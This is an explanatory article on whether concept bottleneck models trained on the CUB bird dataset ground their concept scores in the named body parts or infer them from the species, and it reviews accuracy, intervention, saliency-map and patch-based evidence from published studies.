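# Do concept bottleneck models learn the concepts or only the class, and how can one tell?

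## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what would it mean for it to learn only the class?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two stages. The first stage turns the input, usually an image, into scores for concepts that people have named beforehand, such as "black crown" or "striped wing" for a bird. The second stage predicts the class, in this case the species, from those scores alone. Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already worked this way in 2009, but they became less common as more accurate networks learned to predict the class directly from pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an ordinary image classifier, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and during training penalised each unit for disagreeing with the human label for its concept.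 Many more papers followed. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) covers 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

Concept bottleneck models are attractive because their concept scores look like reasons for the prediction. A user can read the scores to see why the model called a bird a goldfinch, and can overwrite a score that seems wrong and see how the prediction changes. In both cases, the user assumes that the score for "black crown" depends on the crown in the photograph. That assumption may be false, because on the bird photographs that most of this research uses, a network could recognise the species by any means and then return the attributes that the species normally has.

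### From pixels to species

Koh and colleagues write the model as $\hat y = f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the image. The concept predictor $g$ returns a score for each of $k$ concepts, and the label predictor $f$ maps those $k$ scores to a class.

The bird model of Koh and colleagues classifies a photograph in two stages. The first stage, the concept predictor, is Inception-v3, an image network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which they trained further on birds. It takes a crop of 299 by 299 pixels and outputs 112 scores, one per concept. For a photograph of a male American goldfinch in summer, which has a yellow body, black wings with pale bars, and a black cap, it might give 0.97 for "black crown", 0.95 for "yellow breast", 0.90 for "cone-shaped bill" and 0.02 for "red crown" (these figures are invented). The second stage, the label predictor, is a single linear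 layer with one weight per concept for each of 200 species. For each species, it multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results, and the species with the largest total is the prediction. A high "black crown" score raises the total for the goldfinch and lowers it for birds with red or white crowns. The layer of scores is called a bottleneck because the label predictor receives nothing else from the photograph.

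Each training example $i$ consists of a photograph $x_i$, a list $c_i$ of concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and the species $y_i$. A concept loss $L_C$ measures how far a concept score is from its label, and a class loss $L_Y$ measures how far the predicted species is from the true one. Koh and colleagues combine the two losses in three ways.

*Independent* training fits the two halves separately. The label predictor learns from the human concept labels, although at test time it will have to work from predicted scores:

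$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Sequential* training uses the same concept predictor $\hat g$, freezes it, and fits the label predictor to the scores it really produces, mistakes included:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both halves at once, on a weighted sum:

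$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of each concept's loss relative to the class loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for birds. Because the losses are summed over 112 concepts, the average concept loss has a weight of about 1.1, compared with 1 for the class loss.

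Only joint training sends the class loss back through the concept scores to the concept predictor $g$, so a score can drift away from its label if that helps to tell species apart. Independent and sequential training don't, and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, conclude that models trained in these two ways have "no incentive to learn the targets before the concept layer", where the targets are the classes. This is right about the class loss, but the concept loss can create the same incentive if the concept labels themselves identify the class, as they do in the usual bird benchmark.

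### The birds and their labels

That benchmark is CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 species, about 60 for most species. For each photograph, a worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered 28 questions about the bird's appearance, such as the colour of its belly or the shape of its bill. Counting each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no attribute gives 312 attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. Five workers per photograph also clicked on the positions of 15 body parts, or marked a part as not visible, and the dataset keeps the median position. These keypoints let a researcher find the crown in a photograph and check whether the "black crown" score depends on it.

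CUB has no attribute for the colour of the whole head. It has separate ones for the crown, forehead, nape and throat, each with its own keypoint. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) provides a full mapping from concepts to keypoints, but leaves out the bird's size, overall shape and primary colour, which belong to no part. For those concepts, it makes little sense to ask whether the model used the right part of the image.

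The raw attribute labels are image-level. Each records what one annotator saw in one photograph and how certain they were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The labels are noisy because the annotators were not birders, and one would tick a red belly where another ticked a rufous one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Most later work on CUB has used this cleaned version. Its labels are class-level, so all photographs of a species have the same 112 values. Koh and colleagues call this a mostly true approximation, but note that a branch may cover the relevant part of the bird and that in many species plumage differs by sex or age.

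The architecture does not require every image of a class to have the same concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs on knee X-rays, where two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different concept labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with playing cards. If the class is "two of hearts" and the concepts are rank and suit, every image of the class must show a two and a heart. If the class is a poker hand such as a straight flush, many different sets of cards qualify, so each image needs its own labels to record which cards it shows.

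### The hypothesis

Class-level labels form a table $A$ with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, one per concept. A photograph's concept labels are the row for its species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that no two species have the same row, so the 112 values together identify the species.

The hypothesis is that the concept predictor exploits this by working out which species the photograph shows and returning that species' row. The Alignment Forum post *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* states this most plainly, in a footnote rejecting majority-voted labels because they permit "predicting the class and then using this to deterministically predict all of the features". Suppose that most goldfinch photographs in CUB have the label "black crown", so that the vote gives it to all of them. The network would recognise a goldfinch from the yellow body, the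 barred wings and perhaps the thistle the bird is sitting on, then give "black crown" a high score whether or not the picture shows one. A predictor that has learned only the class would give the same crown score if somebody repainted the crown and left the rest of the evidence for the species unchanged.

A little probability shows how strongly the labels invite this. A concept predictor that fits class-level labels as well as possible should give, for concept $j$ and image $x$, the probability that the label is 1. Since the label depends on nothing but the species, that probability is

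$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, A_{sj}$$

or in words, the total probability of all the species whose row has a black crown. (Koh and colleagues give extra weight to positive labels, because they are rarer. That shifts the ideal score, but it still depends on the image only through this sum.) So the ideal output is exactly what a species classifier followed by a table would produce.

The formula determines the best score but not how a network computes it, so it doesn't prove the hypothesis. If the crown in the picture is plainly black, nearly all the species the bird might be have black crowns, so the sum is close to 1. A network can reach that score by looking at the crown, without identifying the species. The two methods give different scores only when the bird doesn't match its species' row in the table. A female goldfinch, for example, has no black cap but is labelled as having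 one, so a network that reads her crown correctly is penalised. Training therefore favours the table wherever the two methods differ, but experiments are needed to find out how often they differ and whether a real network learns to use the table.

### Three accounts of one score

Suppose a model gives the male goldfinch 0.97 for "black crown", correctly. At least three things could lie behind the number.

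The first is *part reading*, in which the predictor detected dark feathers on top of the head. A user would expect this from the concept's name.

In *correlated-part reading*, the model scores "black crown" from other parts that tend to go with one, such as a yellow breast and barred wings, without identifying the species. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, argue that a concept predictor should use only the features in the concept's own region, a property they call locality. Features elsewhere have no bearing on whether the concept is present, so a predictor that relies on them may be relying on a spurious correlation. Birders also use such correlations. Somebody who sees a goldfinch in June with its head behind a leaf might guess that it has a black cap, and often be right. Raman and colleagues treat it as a misconception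 that this kind of inference is acceptable in a concept predictor. They grant that such predictors can be accurate, but argue that they endanger the separation between concepts and labels. It also seems relevant that the birder knows she is guessing, while a user who reads "black crown: 0.97" will take it as a report on this particular bird.

In *class lookup*, which is the hypothesis itself, the predictor recognises a goldfinch and returns the concepts that goldfinches have. This is not sharply distinct from correlated-part reading, since enough correlated parts will identify a species, and a network might also narrow the bird down only to "some kind of finch". In principle, the two differ in whether the outside evidence works by telling species apart. If two species have the same breast and wings but different crowns, a predictor that infers the crown from breast and wings must give both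 the same crown score. Class lookup gives each species its own score, using anything that distinguishes them, even the habitat in the background.

A model can also do both. It might read bill shape from the bill but infer leg colour from the species, because legs are thin and often out of sight. It might use the crown when the crown is visible and the species when it is not. Even a single score on one image can be a sum, partly from the dark feathers and partly from the yellow breast. For most trained models, the sensible question is probably how much each route contributes.

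### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model only learned the class" can mean any of the following.

1. A concept score depends on evidence outside the part that the concept names.
2. That evidence works by identifying the species.
3. The network forms a representation of the class first, and derives the concept scores from it.

They call for different evidence. If a wing score changes when somebody covers the head, then it depends on something outside the wing, but correlated-part reading predicts that as well as class lookup does. To show that the species is at work, one has to separate species cues from parts that merely go together. (Species cues need not even lie outside the part. The exact outline of a goldfinch's cap may be enough to give the bird away.)

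The claim about an internal class representation goes further still, because it concerns the order in which the network computes things. In a standard CBM, all the concept scores are weighted sums of the same list of image features. If that list had one entry per species, the weights could simply be the table $A$, and the network would literally be looking up attributes. But the entries might instead stand for things like "dark patch on top" or "thick short bill", which together could be enough to determine the species even if nothing upstream of the concept scores identifies it. Each of the 112 scores could then draw on whichever features mark out the right species, and so behave like a lookup without an internal class representation.

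A concept score is *grounded* if the model bases it on the visual evidence that a person would use for the concept. Furby and colleagues call this "semantically meaningful" and give the example of a fracture, which a model should predict from the pixels that show the bone and the break. *Leakage* is class information in the scores beyond what the named concepts convey. Scores can be ungrounded without leaking, and they can leak even if they are grounded. Scores that copy the table exactly, all zeros and ones, contain no more information about the class than the labels do, but may still be ungrounded. A crown score that depends on the crown alone may leak if its decimals record a shade of black that only one species has. More information can leak in the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, because it represents each concept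 by a vector and passes that vector to the label predictor. In the CEMs that Saralajew and colleagues trained, each vector has 16 entries, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of the 112 it would receive in a plain CBM. Those numbers can carry information about the species even when every displayed score is grounded.

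## Why do high concept accuracy and successful corrections not settle the matter?

The usual evidence that a CBM has learned its concepts is that its concept scores agree with the labels on new photographs and that its species predictions improve when someone corrects wrong scores. Koh and colleagues reported both results on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Their CBMs got about 97% of the concept labels right, which they took as a sign that the scores line up with the true concepts. In a footnote, they added that a model relying on spurious correlations can also have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. That caveat matters a great deal on CUB because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a model that only recognised species and looked up their attributes could produce both results.

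### How accurate would a pure lookup be?

Imagine a concept predictor that does nothing but class lookup. When it names the right species, all 112 values match the labels. When it names the wrong one, it still gets every value that the two species have in common. If $a$ is the share of photographs on which it names the right species, and $r$ is the average share of concept values that a wrongly named species has in common with the true one, then

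$$\text{concept accuracy} = a + (1 - a)\, r$$

The joint CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels had a concept accuracy of 94.78% and a species accuracy of 72.64%. The species accuracy can stand in for $a$. Each row identifies its species, so the model as a whole would be right exactly as often as the lookup was. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{94.78 - 72.64}{27.36} \approx 0.81$$

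A pure lookup would therefore match the real model's concept accuracy if the species it wrongly named shared about 81% of their concept values (91 out of 112) with the true species. The same calculation gives 84% for the joint model of Koh and colleagues, which has 80.1% species accuracy and 96.9% concept accuracy.

These figures seem easy to reach. Most species lack most of the attributes (Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about one to nine), so even unrelated birds share many labels, such as having no red crown or no hooked bill. A bird classifier also tends to confuse birds that look alike, such as two species of sparrow. Anyone with the trained model could work out the exact figure by comparing the attribute labels of the species it confuses.

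So a lookup would be enough to produce this accuracy, but that doesn't mean the model contains one. Real part detectors that each misjudged about one photograph in twenty would also be 95% accurate.

The two models would spread their mistakes differently, though, and the average does not show this. The lookup would make no mistakes on 73% of photographs and about 21 on each of the others. Part detectors that err independently would make about six on a typical photograph, and would get all 112 concepts right on only about one photograph in 400. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept scores of a CEM, rather than a plain CBM, to yes or no and found that the result differed from the nearest species' row in 3.93 of the 112 entries on average. This is evidence against a literal lookup, which would differ in none. It does not rule out a softer lookup, because a predictor that could not decide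 between three sparrow species might score each concept by how many of the three have it, and rounding those scores could give a mixture that matches no species' row.

### Labels that disagree with the photographs

A lookup by species is wrong about a bird only when the bird differs from its species' class-level labels. To find out how often this happens, Saralajew and colleagues compared those labels with the original image-level labels for the same 112 concepts. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were most certain about discards nearly half the pairs and raises agreement only to about 84%.

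Saralajew and colleagues trace the disagreement to three causes. Two of them, hidden body parts and differences within a species that a majority vote erases, are exceptions that Koh and colleagues had already noted. The third is annotators' mistakes. For example, one photograph shows only the bird's head, but its annotator ticked attributes of the body and tail.

In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator ticked a concept that the species' row lacks. Hidden parts should mostly cause the opposite conflict, where the row has the concept but the annotator did not tick it. They can therefore explain only about a third of the disagreements, or roughly 6% of all pairs. The rest must come mainly from voting and mistakes.

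Saralajew and colleagues argue that a concept predictor that followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, and that an accuracy well above this must come from cues to the species. Their joint CBM is 13 points above it. When they scored CBMs trained on class-level labels against the image-level labels, the agreement was 81%, almost exactly what a model that copied the class-level table perfectly would score.

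This argument is weak because it treats the annotators' answers as a record of what the photographs show. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 95% of the concept values visible in the photographs match the class-level labels, and that annotators answer wrongly 14% of the time, at random. The annotators' labels would then agree with the class-level labels on about 82% of pairs, as they do in CUB. Yet a model that read every part perfectly, without using the species, would score 95% on the class-level labels. The certainty ratings don't rule this out, because an annotator can be certain and still be wrong, for example in calling a rufous belly red.

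There is some evidence that noise of this kind matters. Saralajew and colleagues also trained CBMs on the image-level labels alone. These models agreed with the image-level labels on 80.0% of pairs, but with the class-level labels, which they had never seen, on 84.1%. The network may have averaged out the annotators' mistakes and so ended up closer to the majority vote than a single annotator does. Or it may have recognised the species and returned what annotators usually tick for it. Either way, a model can exceed 82% agreement with the class-level labels without training on them, though 84% is still well below 95%.

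The audit gives reason to be suspicious of very high concept accuracy, but a model that reads each concept from the relevant part could still score above 82%. The suspicion is strongest for hidden parts, since a model that gives the right colour for hidden legs can't have got it from the legs. Even then, it might have inferred the colour from the bill and breast without identifying the species.

### Naming the species from the annotators' answers

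Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could identify a bird's species from the annotators' concept labels alone. They gave a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees the 112 image-level labels for each bird. (Class-level labels would have made the task trivial.) The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy on test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Leaving out the labels that annotators were less sure of didn't improve accuracy, and keeping only the most certain ones made it considerably worse.

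The joint CBM's species accuracy is 72.64%. If its concept scores held only what the annotators had written down, one would expect accuracy closer to 37%, so the scores probably contain other information from the photograph.

The extra information may be legitimate. A yes-or-no label for "black crown" leaves out how black the crown is and how far down the cap extends, and a score between 0 and 1 may preserve some of this. Noise in the labels also lowers the 37.5%, because a classifier that relies on one annotator's mistaken labels will do worse than a network that sees the same parts correctly. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat about 37% as the centre of a "reference band", not as an upper bound on what faithful concepts could achieve. The comparison is a good reason to use probes to measure how much class information the predicted scores contain, but the comparison doesn't show whether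 the extra information came from the crown, the rest of the bird or the background.

### What image-level labels would leave in place

If the shared rows are the problem, one remedy is to drop the majority vote and train on image-level labels, as in the Alignment Forum post on hidden information. Two goldfinches can then have different values for "black crown", so a table with one row per species can't get every label right.

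But a table can still do well. A perfect species classifier followed by the majority-vote table would score 82% on image-level labels, the same figure as the agreement in the audit. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those labels scored 80.0%. A real species classifier would make mistakes and score somewhat below 82%, but the scores are close enough that we can't rule out a lookup from concept accuracy here either.

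A network could also avoid looking at a part without recognising any species, because attributes go together. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 6.1. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another concept, $j$, from those alone. It has a list of rules of the form "if known concept $i$ has value $r$, predict value $q$ for concept $j$". There are $s$ rules. Each is right at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the time when it applies, and each applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. The theorem states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

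$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and predicts "absent" if none does. The $\alpha$ accounts for rules that give the wrong answer, and $(1 - \beta)^s$ for images to which no rule applies.

For example, in an invented set of 100 birds, 50 have a black crown. The nape (the back of the neck) is black in 48 of those 50, and in 2 of the other 50. A model given only the crown predicts a black nape if the crown is black, and a nape that isn't black otherwise. Each of these two rules is right 96% of the time and applies to half the birds, so $\alpha = 0.04$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 2$. The theorem's bound on the error is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, but the model is wrong about only 4 birds in 100, because one of the two rules always applies.

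The bound is loose, and its proof also assumes that the known concepts are independent, since it multiplies together the chances that successive rules don't apply. If three known concepts always occur together, they supply three rules but cover no more birds than one of them does, and the true error can then exceed the bound. The crown-and-nape case doesn't depend on this step, because its two rules together cover every bird, so it still shows that correlated concepts can be predicted from one another.

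This can happen without class-level labels. Even if each of the 100 birds had its own carefully checked labels, a nape score that depended entirely on the crown would still be 96% accurate. The model would be inferring the nape from a correlated part rather than from the class. Its dependence on the crown would show only on the four birds whose crown and nape differ, and such birds would hardly affect the average on an ordinary test set.

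### Corrections taken from the species' row

The other result people cite in support of CBMs is that corrections, usually called *interventions*, improve the models' predictions. To simulate the person making the corrections, Koh and colleagues used an oracle, a program that supplies the true values of the requested concepts.

For knee X-rays, the oracle's values came from radiologists who had read the same X-ray. Replacing the model's values with theirs for two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

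For birds, the oracle replaced related concepts together, for example all the wing colours at once, and took the groups in random order. Species accuracy rose substantially once several groups had been replaced. But the oracle took its values from the class-level labels, so for each visible concept it supplied the species' value, whether or not the bird in the picture matched it. For concepts that weren't visible in the photograph, Koh and colleagues write in the main text that they left the values alone, but in the appendix that they set them to 0. They call the results "still optimistic" because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same values.

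Those assumptions affect how large the gain would be in practice. But the gain can't be evidence about where the concept predictor got its scores, because every correction gives the label predictor another piece of the correct species' row. Suppose a concept predictor only identifies the species and looks up its row, and it mistakes a goldfinch for a yellow warbler. The oracle replaces the warbler's crown, wing and bill values with the goldfinch's. Each change raises the goldfinch's total relative to the warbler's, until the label predictor chooses goldfinch, even though none of the original scores depended on a crown, a wing or a bill. If every part is visible and the oracle replaces all 112 values, the label predictor receives the complete row and the concept predictor no longer contributes anything.

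Failed corrections are more informative than successful ones. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on X-rays with very little weight on the concept loss, and replacing its predicted concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Its label predictor had evidently learned to use the scores as something other than the named concepts. A successful correction shows that the label predictor responds sensibly to the values it receives, but it doesn't test the part of the model that predicts the concepts.

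### Corrections made by looking at the bird

The oracle's corrections differ from a person's when a bird doesn't match its row. Suppose again that the row for the goldfinch lists a black crown, and that a model correctly gives a female goldfinch a low score for it. The oracle would raise that score, which might well improve the species prediction even though this bird has no black crown. A person who looked at her crown would leave the low score alone. If the model had given a high score, the person would lower it, and the total for the goldfinch would fall.

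Saralajew and colleagues make this argument more generally. The label predictor learns how to interpret a concept score from the scores the model produces. If the score for "curved beak" has followed cues to the species, the label predictor will have learned to treat it as evidence about the species. A value that someone enters after inspecting the beak then means something different from the values the predictor trained on, and may have the wrong effect. This applies to sequential and joint training. With independent training, the label predictor learns from the human labels instead, but if those are class-level labels, it still learns that every goldfinch has a black crown. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the right parts, which they think is necessary for corrections to make sense, but they did not test corrections.

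Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had people correct concepts while looking at the photographs. Participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, and some worked with a CBM that displayed six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". This group could switch any concept on or off and see the prediction change. Bogani and colleagues used 20 CUB photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, because with class-level labels a bird can be labelled as having a striped chest even when it was photographed from behind.

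People were much less thorough than an oracle. They changed 33% of the concept values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right, and 30 of the 86 participants who could make corrections never made any. Participants named the right species on 88% of trials with at least one correction, compared with 79% of trials without. They chose when to intervene, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference.

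These figures measure the participants' final answers, not how often the model's revised prediction was right or whether its original scores depended on the chest and the throat. The experiment is also poorly suited to testing for class lookup, because Bogani and colleagues trained the concept predictor without photographs of either sparrow. The predictor was never trained on the rows for these two species, although it could have used the row of a similar sparrow.

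To use corrections as evidence about lookup, one would need birds that visibly differ from their species' row and a record of the scores before anyone changed them. A lookup would give the female goldfinch a high "black crown" score, which a person looking at her would have to correct. If the predictor had based the score on her crown, the person would have nothing to correct.

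## Where in the image does a concept predictor look?

Researchers have tried to find out which pixels a concept score depends on, since neither concept accuracy nor a successful correction shows this. They compute how much each pixel of a photograph contributes to the score and display the contributions as a picture, called a *saliency map*. If a model predicts "black crown" from the crown, the crown should stand out in the map for that concept.

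### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the score at each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients can miss strong evidence. Once the score for a black crown is close to its maximum, making the crown a little blacker barely changes it, so the crown's pixels get gradients near zero even though the score depends on them.

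Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called *Integrated Gradients* to deal with this. It starts from a baseline image that contains no information, such as an all-black one, turns it into the photograph in small steps, and averages the gradient over the steps. The contribution of pixel $i$ to the score $g_j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

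where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input a contribution of zero. On the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the function.

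The pixels' contributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If the "black crown" score is 0.97 for the goldfinch and 0.02 for the baseline (invented figures), the contributions total 0.95, and one can ask how much of that comes from the crown. The answer depends on the baseline, though. With an all-black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every perfectly black pixel, so a perfectly black crown would get no credit, even if the score depended on nothing else.

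### Maps that cover the whole bird

Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline instead. They made maps for a joint and an independent CBM trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", which groups the concepts for solid, spotted and striped wings, the maps covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg colour", they tried Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. None highlighted the leg in either model.

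The independent model's result is more interesting because the class loss can't have made its score depend on regions other than the leg, though the class-level labels could have.

But Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a few example photographs, all from the training set, and did not count how often the maps missed the part. They also warned that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks". A few pictures are far too little evidence for their broader conclusion that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

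In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a different network and also used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. This method passes a concept's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. The relevance again spread over the whole bird, most often with a strong response at the eyes. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were similar.

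Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from the strongest point of each map to the part's keypoint. With LRP, it averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in an image of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, and two random points on the bird would be closer, so 100 pixels may be no better than choosing a random point on the bird. With Integrated Gradients on the same model, the distance was about a third larger for most parts, so some of the distance must come from the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that errors of the model and errors of the attribution method are hard to tell apart.

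A "wing pattern" map made with Integrated Gradients might cover the whole bird partly because the method picks up the bird's shape from the photograph, which is a reason to distrust such maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one block of layers at a time, and recomputed the maps. For a photograph of a junco, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the bird after they had randomised several blocks. This may be because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map retains some of the photograph's structure.

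The leg result is harder to dismiss than the wing result because plain gradients also missed the leg, and they did change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. However, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures in these checks may be artefacts of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used.

### The concept trustworthiness score

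Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the example pictures with a benchmark. They crop each CUB photograph to the bird, resize it, and do the following for every concept that names a part:

1. Compute a localisation map. For ordinary CBMs they use Grad-CAM++, a method that estimates how much each cell in the network's last grid of features contributes to the score.
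2. Stretch this coarse grid to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
3. Draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around that point.
4. Check whether the annotated part lies inside the box.

The *concept trustworthiness score* is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over the concepts:

$$S = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|I_j|} \sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the part named by } j \text{ is inside the box}\}$$

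Here $k$ is the number of concepts tested and $I_j$ is the set of photographs that contain concept $j$. Huang and colleagues tested CBMs built on eight backbones, the image networks that supply the features. They also tested their own model, which is designed to predict concepts from separate regions. The scores below are percentages.

| Backbone | Ordinary CBM: species accuracy | Ordinary CBM: trustworthiness | Huang and colleagues' model: trustworthiness |
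|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.2 | 22.6 | 62.8 |
| ResNet34 | 79.1 | 21.1 | 70.5 |
| ResNet152 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 78.8 | 24.6 | 70.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.4 | 26.2 | 65.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.3 | 13.7 | 47.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 12.4 | 46.3 |
| Swin-S | 81.5 | 11.7 | 42.4 |

Three other kinds of CBM scored between 10.4 and 46.4. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the concepts an ordinary CBM learns are untrustworthy.

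The ordinary CBM's scores are close to chance. If the input images are 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these backbones, the box covers about 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would pass at most about 16% of the time. The convolutional networks (the ResNets and DenseNets) do a little better than that, and the vision transformers (the last three backbones in the table) do a little worse. Huang and colleagues chose Grad-CAM++ because it performed best among the similar methods they compared, so the choice of method did not put the older models at a disadvantage.

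A low score can still mean either that the predictor uses the wrong part or that the map puts the evidence in the wrong place. Stretching the grid over the photograph assumes that the top left cell describes the top left of the picture, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks don't guarantee this. By the last layer, each cell's receptive field covers most or all of the image. A cell over the belly may therefore hold information about the crown, and a peak there could come from a correct reading of the crown.

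Much of the evidence for this problem comes from prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its regions with learned examples. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that noise or JPEG compression could distort these comparisons, so regions that the network scores as similar may look different to a person. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that the activation in a highlighted region often depends on parts of the image outside it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) adds that stretching a coarse grid of activations over the image makes the method appear to have estimated a value for every pixel.

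Some of the transformers' low scores might also be due to Grad-CAM++ misplacing the evidence, since it was designed for convolutional networks. The last column of the table is not a like-for-like comparison either, because Huang and colleagues' model produces its own localisation maps and was trained to move the maps of different parts away from each other.

Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary CBMs go wrong because they average the features over the whole grid before predicting any concept. Averaging lets a "black crown" score depend on the belly, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn to do this, which has more to do with the labels.

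### Patches of known size

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem of misplaced evidence by using a network in which each feature can depend on only a small patch of the image. In most convolutional networks, many layers combine each position with its eight neighbours, so deeper features depend on larger patches. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet by replacing many of these operations with ones that use only the position itself. In the largest version, each feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels.

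For every patch and every concept $j$, the predictor of Saralajew and colleagues computes a vector $z_j$ and measures how closely it points in the same direction as a learned vector $p_j$ for the concept. The concept score is the best match over all patch positions $(u, v)$:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_j(u,v),\, p_j\big)$$

The whole score therefore comes from a single patch covering about 2% of the image, and anyone can find that patch without a saliency method.

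Saralajew and colleagues trained this model once with class-level labels and once with image-level labels, and gave it no part locations either time. They then checked whether the centre of the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct keypoint in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases in which the concept was present, the annotator was fairly certain, the model predicted the concept, and the part was visible. That left about 68,000 cases for the class-level model and 77,000 for the image-level model. The table gives the share of these cases in which the centre was within that distance.

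| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A randomly chosen patch would be near enough to a part in the middle of the picture about 10% of the time, and to a part near the edge less often. With image-level labels, the model does no better than a random choice on tails and legs. With class-level labels, it finds the tail in only 1% of cases, which suggests that something is drawing the peaks elsewhere.

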